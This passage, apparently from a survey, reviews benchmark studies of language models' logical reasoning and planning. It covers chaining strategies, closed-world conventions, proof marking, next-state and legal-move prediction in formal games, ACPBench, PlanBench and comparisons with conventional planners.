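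Some prompts asked only for an answer or for step-by-step reasoning. Others explained a strategy with an example. The strategies were forward chaining ("bottom-up"), backward chaining ("top-down"), and the magic set transformation, which works backward to find the relevant rules and then chains forward using only those. A response counted as faithful if it contained all the required facts and rules in the order the strategy prescribed. In the table, the two faithfulness columns are percentages of the correct answers only.

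| Model | Tested | Accuracy, no strategy | Average tokens written, no strategy | Accuracy, bottom-up | Faithful, bottom-up | Faithful, top-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | December 2023 | 83% | 2 | 95% | 94% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 73% | 88 | 98% | 97% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 93% | 300 | 95% | 99.7% | 72% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 83% | 316 | 97% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek R1 | June 2025 | 94% | 1,812 | 97% | 100% | 97% |
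| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 99% | 214 | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| o3 | June 2025 | 97% | 891 | 100% | 100% | Not reported |

The other two models from December 2023, GPT-3.5 and the original Gemini, scored no better than chance without a strategy and about 70% with bottom-up prompts. All three models from 2024 were most accurate with bottom-up prompts, though for GPT-4o the difference was negligible.

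Bottom-up (forward) chaining probably worked best because it is close to how models already reason. McGinness and Baumgartner cite earlier research showing that models mostly reason forward when they write a chain of thought. Forward chaining also suits writing from left to right, since each sentence can build on facts already stated, while in a backward proof the model has to keep track of unproved subgoals. The experiments did not test these explanations separately.

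GPT-4 was an exception, scoring highest (98.7% accuracy) on top-down prompts. But it followed the top-down order in fewer than half of its correct answers, so the score does not show that backward chaining helped. It may have benefited from the longer prompt or the worked example while reasoning in a different order.

When the prompt gave no strategy, GPT-4 usually wrote just "True" or "False" in December 2023, while GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus wrote about 300 tokens in 2024. McGinness and Baumgartner inferred from this difference that the newer models had been trained to reason step by step, or had hidden instructions to do so, and that this explained nearly all the progress between the two dates. When GPT-4 was given an example of step-by-step reasoning, it was about as accurate as the newer models.

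The token counts are good evidence that the newer models wrote out their reasoning without being asked, but it is unclear from them whether training or a hidden prompt was responsible. They are also weak evidence that reasoning ability had "stalled" (the title's word), because GPT-4 with the right prompt already scored 94% to 99% on these short problems, which left little room for a better model to score higher.

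The perfect scores of 2025 also warrant some caution. Because of limits on access, o3 completed only 123 of the bottom-up problems, and a model that failed 2% of the time would have about an 8% chance of getting all 123 right. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step thinking but gave no example, o3 scored 90.7%, lower than with no instructions.

### Irrelevant premises and wasted steps

A model can reach the right conclusion and still search badly. Opedal, Zengaffinen and colleagues measured this in *Are Language Models Efficient Reasoners?* (October 2025), using arithmetic word problems that they generated from logic programs, which are sets of facts and rules that a computer can run. They added irrelevant premises, some of which could be combined to derive further true but useless facts. They then matched each step a model wrote to a step in the logic program and compared the model's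 proof with the shortest one.

Even one irrelevant premise often lowered accuracy, and adding more lowered it further. The models usually did better on equally long problems without irrelevant premises, so length alone did not explain the drop. When about half the premises were irrelevant, about half the facts the models derived were unnecessary.

That proportion is roughly what one would expect from forward chaining with no regard for the goal, but the goal did have some influence on the models' steps. When the question was how many cats Ryan has, for example, they wasted more steps on irrelevant premises that mentioned Ryan or cats than on other irrelevant premises. Opedal and colleagues suggest that the models were using overlap with the question as a rough guide to relevance. This heuristic is useful in general but fails when the distractors share the question's vocabulary.

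With larger rule sets, such detours make the derivation longer, which makes a mistake more likely. Word problems also require arithmetic, and they need more interpretation than PrOntoQA, so the search may not explain the whole drop in accuracy.

### When a statement does not follow

In every PrOntoQA question, either the statement or its negation follows from the rules, but real records often establish neither. For example, a company's records may show that a piece of software passed its tests but not mention approval to deploy it. Whether the software counts as unapproved depends on whether the records are complete.

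Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026), in *ClosureBench*, test whether models follow an explicit convention for such gaps. In one of their scenarios, Service F has passed its unit tests, and a service may deploy if it has passed its unit tests and has deployment approval. Nothing shows that Service F has approval, so the rule cannot fire. The question is whether Service F may deploy, and the correct answer depends on which of three conventions the prompt states:

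- Under the open-world assumption, whatever is neither stated nor derivable is unknown, so the answer is "unknown".
- Under the closed-world assumption, it is false, so the answer is "false".
- Under the local closed-world assumption, it is false only for the kinds of fact that the prompt lists as complete. Permission to deploy is on the list here, so the answer is "false". If it were not on the list, the answer would be "unknown".

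The benchmark has 320 scenarios from eight fields, such as hospital access and library services. Each appears under all three conventions, which makes 960 questions. In 128 scenarios the answer is the same under all three, because the target statement is either derivable or explicitly denied. In the other 192 the target is neither derivable nor denied, so the answer depends on the convention. A program sets the correct answers. It first uses forward chaining to derive every statement that follows from the rules. If the target is not among them, the program checks for an explicit denial and applies the convention only if it finds none.

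A model that uses one convention for every question can score 70% overall, but it never gets all three versions of any of the 192 changing scenarios right. Belardinelli and colleagues therefore report how often a model gets all three right in those scenarios. The table shows averages over three runs. Its last two columns cover only the questions with missing targets under the local convention.

| Model | All 960 questions | All three versions right, 192 scenarios | Listed as complete, so "false" | Not listed, so "unknown" |
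|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.86% | 99.31% | 99.65% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.59% | 78.47% | 56.95% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.61% | 77.43% | 62.15% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.31% | 68.75% | 49.65% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 80.38% | 27.60% | 31.60% | 31.25% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.18% | 18.23% | 4.51% | 52.43% |

The typical mistake was to answer "unknown" when the prompt listed that kind of fact as complete. In each run, DeepSeek V4 Pro got at least one version wrong in about 43 of the 192 scenarios with a missing target. It made no mistakes in the 64 scenarios where the target was derivable, so the errors were not failures of chaining. The rule sets are small, so the benchmark provides little evidence about long derivations. It mainly tests what a model does after chaining has finished without producing the target.

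The prompt also requires the answer before the explanation, so a model that doesn't reason privately first must answer before writing down which rules apply. A different format might produce better scores.

Belardinelli and colleagues then changed the task to see whether the same mistakes affected decisions. In one version the model had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked for more information in about 22% of the cases where the complete records already justified a denial, and Llama 4 Scout did so in about 46%.

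Another version gave the model two sources, only one of which was complete for the listed kinds of fact. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly treated a fact's absence from the incomplete source as a "no" in about 30% of the relevant cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro never did this, but it failed to treat absence from the complete source as a "no" about 14% of the time.

The last version was a three-turn conversation in which the list of complete facts changed. When the list shrank but still covered the target, the correct answer was still "false". Llama 4 Scout switched to "unknown" in 97% of these cases, Mistral Medium 3.5 in a third and Llama 4 Maverick in none.

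Maverick's near-perfect results suggest that the questions are clear and the expected answers correct. They also show that this skill doesn't simply follow general ability, since DeepSeek V4 Pro is newer and did much worse. The study tested none of the leading closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it cannot show whether they make the same mistakes. All the questions come from templates, and real records rarely list what they cover completely.

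The main runs used the most deterministic setting available. More random sampling made some models less dependable. DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall accuracy fell by only three points, but it got all three versions right in 61% of changing scenarios, down from 77%.

### Marking answers and marking proofs

A high score on true-or-false questions may include many lucky guesses. GPT-4 scored 83% with almost no written reasoning, which is what a model would get if it could solve two-thirds of the problems and guessed on the rest. Marking the proof makes luck much less likely, but a mismatch between proof and answer can have several causes.

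Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, sorted 10,830 responses from ten models by whether the answer was right, whether every written step followed from the premises, and whether the correct steps were enough to prove the conclusion. GPT-4o translated each response into formal logic, and a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, then checked it. In one example GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o both answered correctly, but GPT-3.5 had introduced unsupported facts and contradicted a premise. Reasoning models, especially DeepSeek R1, wrote more coherent proofs than general models whose answers were about as accurate.

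A model that gives a right answer with a wrong proof may have guessed, taken a shortcut, or derived the answer properly and explained it badly. *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5 on syllogisms, two-premise arguments such as "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". When long random symbols replaced the words, GPT-5 made every decision correctly, but 25 of its explanations were wrong. *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026), which reports the same experiment, puts this at about 10% of the correct decisions. The prompt asked for a diagram of overlapping circles where possible, but GPT-5 may have reached its decisions in some other way. The errors therefore show that its explanations are unreliable, but don't establish that it was guessing.

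The gap between right answers and sound reasoning can be much wider when the problem does not supply the rules. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), Grok 3 mini found the right answer to 71.5% of a set of inequality problems, but only 6% of its solutions had both the right answer and sound steps throughout. Finding a plausible bound by trying a few numbers is far easier than proving it.

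Conversely, a model can take correct steps and still give a wrong answer. It may have stopped too early, which is a failure of search, or it may have finished the proof and then written "true" where the question called for "false", which is a reporting error. A reader can distinguish the two only by checking the written steps.

A model can make a faulty step even when it knows the rule. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, asked 24 models to write and check proofs in a small formal language, and a program judged the results. Models often wrote inferences that they rejected when shown those inferences in isolation. Grading proofs also revealed large differences between models that had scored similarly when graded on their answers. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were within four points of each other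 on a well-known set of mathematics problems, but scored 35%, 49% and 94% on one of the easier proof-writing tasks.

Proof scores also depend on the checker. In one of McGinness and Baumgartner's papers, an automatic parser gave Claude 3 Opus a low score for following the bottom-up order because the model listed the rules before the facts. Their other paper reports the same accuracy and token counts for Claude, but there the researchers reviewed many responses by hand, and its faithfulness was 96%. Zheng and colleagues found that their translation into logic was nearly perfect on simple generated sentences but led to the expected verdict only about 71% of the time on a human-written dataset.

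A checker can also be too lenient. Suppose a model shows that Fae is a carnivore, then that Fae is a mammal, invents a rule that no mammal is herbivorous, and concludes that Fae is not herbivorous. The conclusion follows from the given rule about carnivores, so a checker that tests only whether each fact is derivable would accept it. Saparov and colleagues prevented this in their 2023 study by also requiring each step to come directly after one of its premises.

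Answer accuracy may rank models or conditions fairly well and still be a poor guide to whether a particular answer rests on a valid derivation. Saparov and He found that accuracy closely tracked their most lenient proof score across 48 experimental conditions, and concluded that answer accuracy was a reasonable measure of reasoning. But when McGinness and Baumgartner compared individual responses from the 2024 models, they found only a weak to medium correlation between complete reasoning and a correct answer.

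Marking a proof is hardest when the correct answer is that a statement does not follow. In ClosureBench's 192 changing scenarios, no chain of steps ends in the target statement. The justification is that every rule whose conditions hold has fired and the target is still missing. Checking this requires the whole rule closure (every statement that follows from the given facts and rules), which a model answering a single true-or-false question never has to write down.

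## Tests that ask for the next state or for everything that follows

Some tests make a model list everything that follows from what it is given. A full list is much harder to guess than "true" or "false", and a wrong list is often the right answer to a different question, which helps explain the mistake.

### Scoring a list

In the six-letter example (p → r, q → s, r ∧ s → t and t → u, starting from p and q), the immediate successor states are {p, q, r} and {p, q, s}, the one-round consequences are {p, q, r, s}, and the rule closure contains all six letters. Precision is the share of items in an answer that are correct, and recall is the share of correct items that the answer contains. In the table, an item is a single fact in the first five rows and a whole state in the last three.

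| Question | Answer | Precision | Recall | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | {p, q, r, s, t, u} | 67% | 100% | Chained too far and gave the closure |
| One round | {p, q, r, s, t} | 80% | 100% | Used r and s in the round that produced them |
| One round | {p, q, r, s, w} | 80% | 100% | Invented a fact |
| One round | {p, q, r} | 100% | 75% | Applied only one rule |
| Closure | {p, q, r, s} | 100% | 67% | Stopped after one round |
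| Successors | {p, q, r} | 100% | 50% | Missed an alternative |
| Successors | {p, q, r, s} | 0% | 0% | Merged the two alternatives |
| Successors, when rules consume their conditions | {p, q, r} and {p, q, s} | 0% | 0% | Forgot that p or q was gone |

The answers with t and w get the same scores, even though t follows at a later step and w never follows. To tell these mistakes apart, a marker has to check whether the extra facts are in the closure.

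Answers to successor questions need to be marked as whole states. The two correct states together contain p, q, r and s, so a marker who pooled their facts would give the merged answer full marks. Even when whole states are marked, a model that answers {p, q, r, s} may have made two moves instead of merging the states, because two moves also lead to that state. Rules that consume their conditions remove this ambiguity, since two moves then lead to {r, s} and no sequence of moves produces {p, q, r, s}.

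The choice of problem also matters, because all three questions would have the answer {p, q, r} if p → r were the only rule. Successors differ from one-round consequences only if at least two rules can fire at once, and one-round consequences differ from the closure only if a conclusion lets another rule fire.

Studies usually report a single number per answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The Jaccard index is the number of items in both the answer and the correct set, divided by the number in either. Exact match gives one point if the two sets are identical and zero otherwise. If a model answers the closure question with {p, q, r, s}, its F1 is 80%, its Jaccard index is 67% and its exact-match score is zero.

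### One conclusion at a time

*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) tested whether models could generate every implication of a rule set. It used the RuleTaker problems and trained two versions of T5-11B, a transformer with 11 billion parameters. One wrote all the implications at once. The other wrote one new conclusion that required a single rule application. A program added that conclusion to the facts and ran the model again, repeating this until the model wrote "None". This second method is forward chaining in which the model picks each step and a conventional program runs the loop.

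Both versions trained on rule sets built for questions up to three steps deep. The table shows their results under the closed-world assumption.

| Rule sets built for questions up to | F1, all at once | F1, one at a time | Exact set, all at once | Exact set, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps deep | 98.9% | 99.8% | 92.5% | 98.8% |
| Five steps deep | 94.5% | 99.5% | 44.6% | 93.9% |

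On the deeper rule sets, the all-at-once model had an F1 of 94.5% but got more than half of the sets wrong, because a single error made the whole answer wrong and each set had about ten implications on average and up to 21. The step-by-step model got 93.9% of the sets entirely right, which corresponds to about 99.4% accuracy per step if errors were independent.

The two methods differed similarly when proving single statements. After training up to depth three, the all-at-once method gave correct proofs for 27.4% of the depth-five questions, and the step-by-step method for 87.8%. Tafjord and colleagues also tested the model on each step of the all-at-once proofs as a separate question. Only 13.8% of the depth-five proofs were correct and had every step confirmed, so the model failed to confirm at least one step in about half of its correct proofs.

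At depths one to three, which both models had seen in training, the all-at-once model wrote correct proofs more often. The loop helped by turning a deep problem into a series of one-step problems like those in the training data. But the looped model derived everything before looking for the statement in question, and the growing list of facts could exceed its default limit of 512 tokens.

A single step in ProofWriter is easier than listing every immediate successor, because the model needs to produce only one valid conclusion. But it also has to detect when nothing new follows in order to stop at the right point.

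### Rules about categories

Hosokawa, Chakraborty and Morita (2025), in *Assessing Logical Inference Capabilities of Large Language Models*, tested two general models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, without giving them any special training. The tests used six rules from RDF Schema, a web standard for describing categories and relations. Under one rule, if every member of category X belongs to category Y, and a is an X, then a is a Y. Another is used to infer what kind of thing has a given property. Each task needed one, two or three of these rules.

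For the same task, the researchers gave the model the necessary rules merged into one, the necessary rules separately, or all six rules to choose from. A conventional reasoner supplied the correct conclusions. The facts came from public databases, from altered versions of them, or from random strings. The strongest alteration shuffled every name into a new position, so that an individual's name could appear where a category belonged. A milder version also shuffled the names but rewrote them in the usual style for their new roles. The table gives average F1 scores for the three-rule tasks.

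| Facts | GPT-4o, merged rule | GPT-4o, choosing from six | GPT-4o mini, merged rule | GPT-4o mini, choosing from six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Shuffled | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Shuffled, names restyled | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Random strings | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.56 |

Misleading names lowered GPT-4o's scores, but meaningless names hardly affected them. Restyling the names recovered some of the loss, so both models evidently used capitals and underscores as clues to what kind of thing a name referred to. Scores fell on every kind of data when the models had to choose among the rules.

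In one case, the prompt told GPT-4o mini that anything with a "residence" is a person and that Camille Leblanc-Bazinet's residence is Boulder, Colorado. The model correctly concluded that she is a person, but wrongly added that Boulder is a "Residence". That conclusion would require a statement about what kinds of things residences are, which the prompt did not contain. Like w in the six-letter example, it lies outside the closure and so lowers precision.

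The test shows less about long chains of inference. In Hosokawa and colleagues' example of three merged rules, all three conclusions follow from the premises in one round. A model could do well on such a task and still stop too early on a longer one. The average F1 scores also do not show whether a model mostly missed conclusions or mostly invented them.

### Direct and indirect effects

An action can change one thing directly and then lead to other changes without anyone acting again. For example, turning on a tap changes the tap, and then water fills the cup underneath. Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, separated these two stages. They gave GPT-4 the current state, the action and a description of the rules from 31 text games about science and everyday tasks, and asked for the result. They tested 2,954 transitions, including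 many in which nothing changed.

When something did change, GPT-4 predicted the direct effects correctly in at most 77.1% of cases and the indirect effects in at most 49.7%, even though the question about indirect effects supplied the correct result of the first stage. When asked to predict both stages together, it scored at most 59.9%. It often got the action right but left everything else unchanged, as if it had stopped after one round. The changes it missed included some that it predicted correctly when asked about them alone.

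Chaining was only part of the difficulty, because many errors involved temperatures, camera settings and other properties that require arithmetic or background knowledge. Four of the researchers did part of the task themselves, using a sample from the five games where GPT-4 had done worst on direct effects. The sample was chosen so that GPT-4 would get about half right. The researchers averaged 80%, and GPT-4 averaged 49%.

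ActionReasoningBench, a benchmark from the same period, also covered indirect effects, which researchers call ramifications. Its questions concern sequences of actions. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025) point out in *ACPBench Hard* that this format makes the source of a mistake harder to locate, and that ActionReasoningBench relies on another language model to mark open answers.

### Next states and legal moves in games

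Games with formal rules avoid most of these problems. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) used 35 games written in the Game Description Language, a logical notation developed for programs that must play unfamiliar games. An exact simulator computed the correct answers.

A move in this language involves both closure and state change. The program first derives the helper facts that follow from the current position, for example that two squares are adjacent or that a column is complete. One helper fact may depend on others. The program then uses them to derive all the facts of the next state at once. Nothing from the old state persists by default, so a piece stays where it is only if a rule carries it over.

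The researchers gave four models the raw game code and asked them to give the state after a given move, list all legal moves in a position, and give the state after a series of moves from the start of the game. In the last task, the models had to choose five legal moves themselves and give the resulting state. The table shows how often the answer was entirely correct, averaged over the 35 games.

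| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | 95.6% | 83.6% | 80.6% | 31.3% |
| All legal moves | 83.9% | 69.1% | 71.1% | 14.1% |
| State one move from the start | 86.3% | 67.9% | 34.7% | 13.4% |
| State five moves from the start | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| State ten moves from the start | 70.3% | 50.7% | 35.1% | 0.9% |
| Own five moves and final state | 65.3% | 46.9% | 34.7% | 9.6% |

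The prompt allowed no explanation in the answer. The two Gemini models and the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS can reason before they answer, but Llama 3.3 is not a reasoning model and had to start writing the new state immediately. This may explain much of the gap between its results and theirs.

Listing the legal moves was harder than applying a given one. In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the exact next state 85% of the time but the exact list of legal moves only 15% of the time. Its average Jaccard index for those lists was 0.78, so it usually found most of the moves. That can be enough for a player, who needs only one good move, but a search program that leaves out a legal move can miss the only solution.

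The first and third rows both involve a single move, but GPT-OSS scored 80.6% in the first and 34.7% in the third, where it had to work out the starting position from the game code. It did no worse after ten moves than after one, so its errors came mostly from working out the starting position, or from the format of its answers, rather than from the number of moves.

In one small version of checkers, the starting position lists both black and white squares, but the rules carry only the black ones forward, so the white squares should disappear after the first move. The models often kept them, which is the same kind of mistake as keeping p after a rule has consumed it. In this game, Gemini 2.5 Pro got every next state right when it was given the current position, but none right when it had to make one move from the start.

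In another game, *farmers*, the author had apparently forgotten a rule that a player who buys one commodity loses any other kind. The models applied the missing rule anyway. Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the omission when the researchers asked whether the code contained mistakes, but it had not followed the rules as written. Other failures had little to do with reasoning. In *battlebrushes*, the same model repeatedly listed the right facts with the wrong brackets and scored zero.

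Świechowski and colleagues also measured 40 features of each game and correlated them with the exact scores, averaged over all the tasks. A correlation of −1 would mean that scores always fell as the feature increased, and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated.

| Feature of the game | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts are never deleted | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
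| Longest chain of rules within one move | −0.53 | −0.51 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| Number of rules for the next state | −0.49 | −0.60 | −0.43 | −0.45 |
| Number of constant facts those rules use | −0.47 | −0.53 | −0.49 | −0.44 |

All four models did better in games like noughts and crosses, where nothing leaves the board. Llama got every next state right in a large version of that game and none in Reversi, where pieces change colour. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest predictor of failure was how deeply the rules depended on one another within a single move, so even a question about one move can be hard if answering it means applying several rules in sequence.

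These correlations do not establish causes. Games with many rules also tend to have deep rules. The researchers chose some of the 35 games because the models had done especially well or badly on them in a preliminary test. Choosing games this way tends to exaggerate correlations.

Replacing the names in the game code lowered scores on the five-move task. Gemini 2.5 Pro's exact score fell from 73.4% to 64.3% with random strings and to 52.3% with unrelated dictionary words. As in the RDF Schema test, misleading names did more harm than meaningless ones. The paper calls the overall decline mild, which is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro but not for GPT-OSS, whose score fell from 38.9% to 7.9% with random strings.

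### What is possible now and what is ever possible

In planning research, applicability is whether an action can be taken in the current state, and progression is what the action changes. *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) tests both, along with reachability and four related tasks, using yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions in 13 planning domains, such as delivering packages and stacking blocks.

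The progression questions used facts from four groups: facts that stay true, stop being true, become true or stay false. If p and q are true and the rule p → r consumes p, then q stays true, p stops being true, r becomes true, and s, t and u stay false. A model that never removes anything would get only the second group wrong. On the multiple-choice questions across all seven tasks, GPT-4o averaged 78.4% and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview averaged 87.3%.

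*ACPBench Hard* removed the answer options. A model had to list exactly which actions were applicable, or exactly which facts an action would make true and which it would make false. For reachability, it had to name one fact that could never become true, or answer "None" if there was no such fact.

| Model | All applicable actions | All changes from one action | A fact that can never hold |
|---|---|---|---|
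| Mixtral 8x22B | 10% | 68% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 14% | 74% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 78% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 76% | 32% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5% | 77% | 24% |
| o1 mini | 38% | 70% | 60% |
| o1-preview | 44% | 89% | 66% |

The order of difficulty is the same as in the games, but the gap is far wider. Missing actions explain only some of the gap. When the researchers gave partial credit for incomplete lists, o1-preview's score for applicable actions rose from 44% to 57%, and Mixtral's from 10% to 38%. The lists were not especially long, since most states had fewer than ten applicable actions.

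Some low scores may also reflect a misunderstanding of the rules rather than a failure to apply them. In the benchmark's published examples, a short prose description states, for instance, that trucks drive within a city and airplanes fly between airports, but it does not list each action's conditions and effects as the game code does. One of o1-preview's errors was to miss that taking a picture leaves a rover's camera uncalibrated, which a reader would be unlikely to guess.

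*ACPBench Hard* finds some of the correct answers to its reachability question by computing the closure while ignoring deletions, as FF does, and taking facts outside it. But a model needs to find only one such fact, which may be easy to spot without working out the whole closure.

In a harder version, models had to give an action that could never become applicable, which requires considering whether all of an action's conditions can hold at the same time. In the six-letter example, p and u cannot hold together if the rules consume their conditions. o1-preview scored 12%, and no other model scored more than 6%. Nine of o1-preview's 16 correct answers were "None", and four others relied only on the fact that a block cannot be stacked on itself or unstacked from itself.

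The models in this comparison date from 2024 and January 2025, and those in the game study from 2024 and 2025, so the scores do not measure what the best models of late 2026 can do. The differences between tasks may persist even if the scores change, but only new tests could confirm that.

### The same rules with different questions

None of these studies tests one model on the possible next states, the consequences of one round of rule application, and everything that eventually follows, all from the same rules. ProofWriter comes closest. It used the same rule sets for single conclusions and complete lists, but trained a separate model for each. The game study tested the same models on legal moves and next states in the same positions, but not on what could eventually hold. *ACPBench Hard* covered what could eventually hold, but required only one example rather than a complete list.

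The results can be used to estimate how often a model would list all the immediate successor states, which requires finding every legal move and applying each one correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all the legal moves 83.9% of the time and applied a given move correctly 95.6% of the time. If its errors were independent and these averages applied, it would list every successor only about 34% of the time in a position with 20 legal moves that led to different states. The small models that Li and colleagues trained on complete written searches did much better at listing successors, but only on one family of problems with simpler rules.

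It is less clear whether models confuse what follows now with what follows eventually. Suppose a model lists "unload the package" as applicable when the package is not yet in the truck. That action becomes possible after one more move, so the model may have worked too many steps ahead. If it had listed "fly the truck" instead, it would have invented an action. *ACPBench Hard* scores both answers zero, although its validators could distinguish them by checking whether the extra action ever becomes applicable. A more direct test would keep the facts and rules fixed, change only the wording of the question, and compare every answer with all three correct sets.

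## Tests of reaching a goal in planning problems

Solving a planning problem requires a full sequence of steps to a goal. Many different plans may work, so researchers usually have a program carry out the model's plan and check whether it reaches the goal.

### A plan for four blocks

The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time between stacks on a table. A block is "clear" if nothing is on it and the hand isn't holding it. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) gives an instance with four blocks. The red block is on the blue one, the yellow block is on the orange one, and the blue and orange blocks are on the table. The hand is empty, and the goal is to have the orange block on the red one. The shortest plan has four actions.

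| Action | Must hold before | Stops holding | Starts to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack yellow from orange | Yellow on orange, yellow clear, hand empty | All three | Holding yellow, orange clear |
| Put down yellow | Holding yellow | Holding yellow | Yellow on table, yellow clear, hand empty |
| Pick up orange | Orange on table, orange clear, hand empty | All three | Holding orange |
| Stack orange on red | Holding orange, red clear | Both | Orange on red, orange clear, hand empty |

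A validator is a program that starts from the initial state, checks each action's conditions, updates the facts, and checks the goal at the end. It would reject a plan that began by picking up orange, because yellow is on top of it. It would also reject the first three actions alone, because they leave orange in the hand, even though all three are legal.

GPT-4's plan for this instance also moved red onto the table, which took two unnecessary actions. The plan is valid but not optimal, because a shorter one exists. Most tests accept any valid plan and report coverage, the number of problems for which a system finds one.

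Coverage in Blocksworld is weak evidence of search ability, because a simple routine of putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up always works. No move leads to a dead end. Carrying out the routine with hundreds of blocks still requires carefully tracking where each block is. Finding the shortest plan is much harder (NP-hard).

### PlanBench and the early failures

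PlanBench has 600 Blocksworld problems with at most five blocks and 285 Logistics problems about moving packages by truck and plane. It also includes versions that replace the names with misleading words or random strings, which makes no difference to a conventional planner.

GPT-4 found a valid plan for 34.3% of the Blocksworld problems, and its predecessor InstructGPT for 6.8%. GPT-4 did no better when it was given a legal sequence of actions and asked for the resulting state, answering correctly 31.8% of the time. Much of its trouble with planning may therefore have come from errors in tracking the state. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) reported an average success rate of only about 3% in an earlier test on several everyday planning tasks.

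Results like these led some researchers to conclude that language models cannot plan. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that models could help a planner but could not produce correct plans on their own, because they lack an internal model of the world. Later that year, *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* found that OpenAI's first reasoning models succeeded more often than GPT-4 on some tasks and gave more optimal plans, though they still broke rules and made unnecessary moves.

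Some recent models come close to solving PlanBench. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on four PlanBench problem sets, two of which used altered names, without help from a planner. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports far lower results on 600 renamed Blocksworld problems, of which Claude 4.6 solved 60.5% and GPT-5.2 solved 6.2%.

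One possible reason for such differences is how much the models reasoned before answering. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, fell from 92% on ordinary Blocksworld to 18% on a renamed version. QwQ-32B, a much smaller reasoning model, did well on both, but its successful solutions to the renamed problems typically took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens. A model that answers at once or has a tight token limit can't reason at that length.

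### Competing with the best planners

PlanBench has been public since 2022, so models may have seen its problems in training. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 360 new and much larger problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks.

Each prompt contained the domain and the problem in PDDL, a formal language for specifying each action's conditions and effects. It also included two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. The models had one attempt at each problem and no tools. A problem counted as solved only if the plan passed VAL, a validator developed for planning competitions.

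The researchers compared the models with three conventional planners, each limited to 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. LAMA is a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu had each won a track of the 2023 competition. LAMA solved 204 problems, DecStar 227 and Scorpion Maidu 234. The table compares Scorpion Maidu with two language models. "Renamed" means that random strings replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects.

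| Domain (45 problems each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, renamed | GPT-5 | GPT-5, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (painting patterns) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
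| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| All 360 | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more problems than the best planner, Scorpion Maidu. The test allowed only one attempt per problem, so a repeat might narrow or reverse that lead. The lead also depends on the mix of domains. In Childsnack and Spanner, where the same pattern of actions repeats, Gemini solved 89 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 53. In the other six domains, Gemini solved 156 and Scorpion Maidu solved 181.

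These results still refute the claim that language models cannot plan. The models also improved quickly. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 problems, and GPT-4.1 solved 20 with ordinary names and none with random names.

But Gemini left 115 problems, almost a third, unsolved. The planners also left many unsolved. A planner that runs out of time normally returns nothing, while a language model may return a finished-looking plan that contains an illegal action. The validator kept such plans out of the scores. Without a validator, users would have to find the errors some other way.

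#### Renamed problems

With random names in the problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer and GPT-5 solved 53 fewer. DeepSeek R1 solved 93, down from 157. Meaningful names clearly help, but the strongest model depended on them much less.

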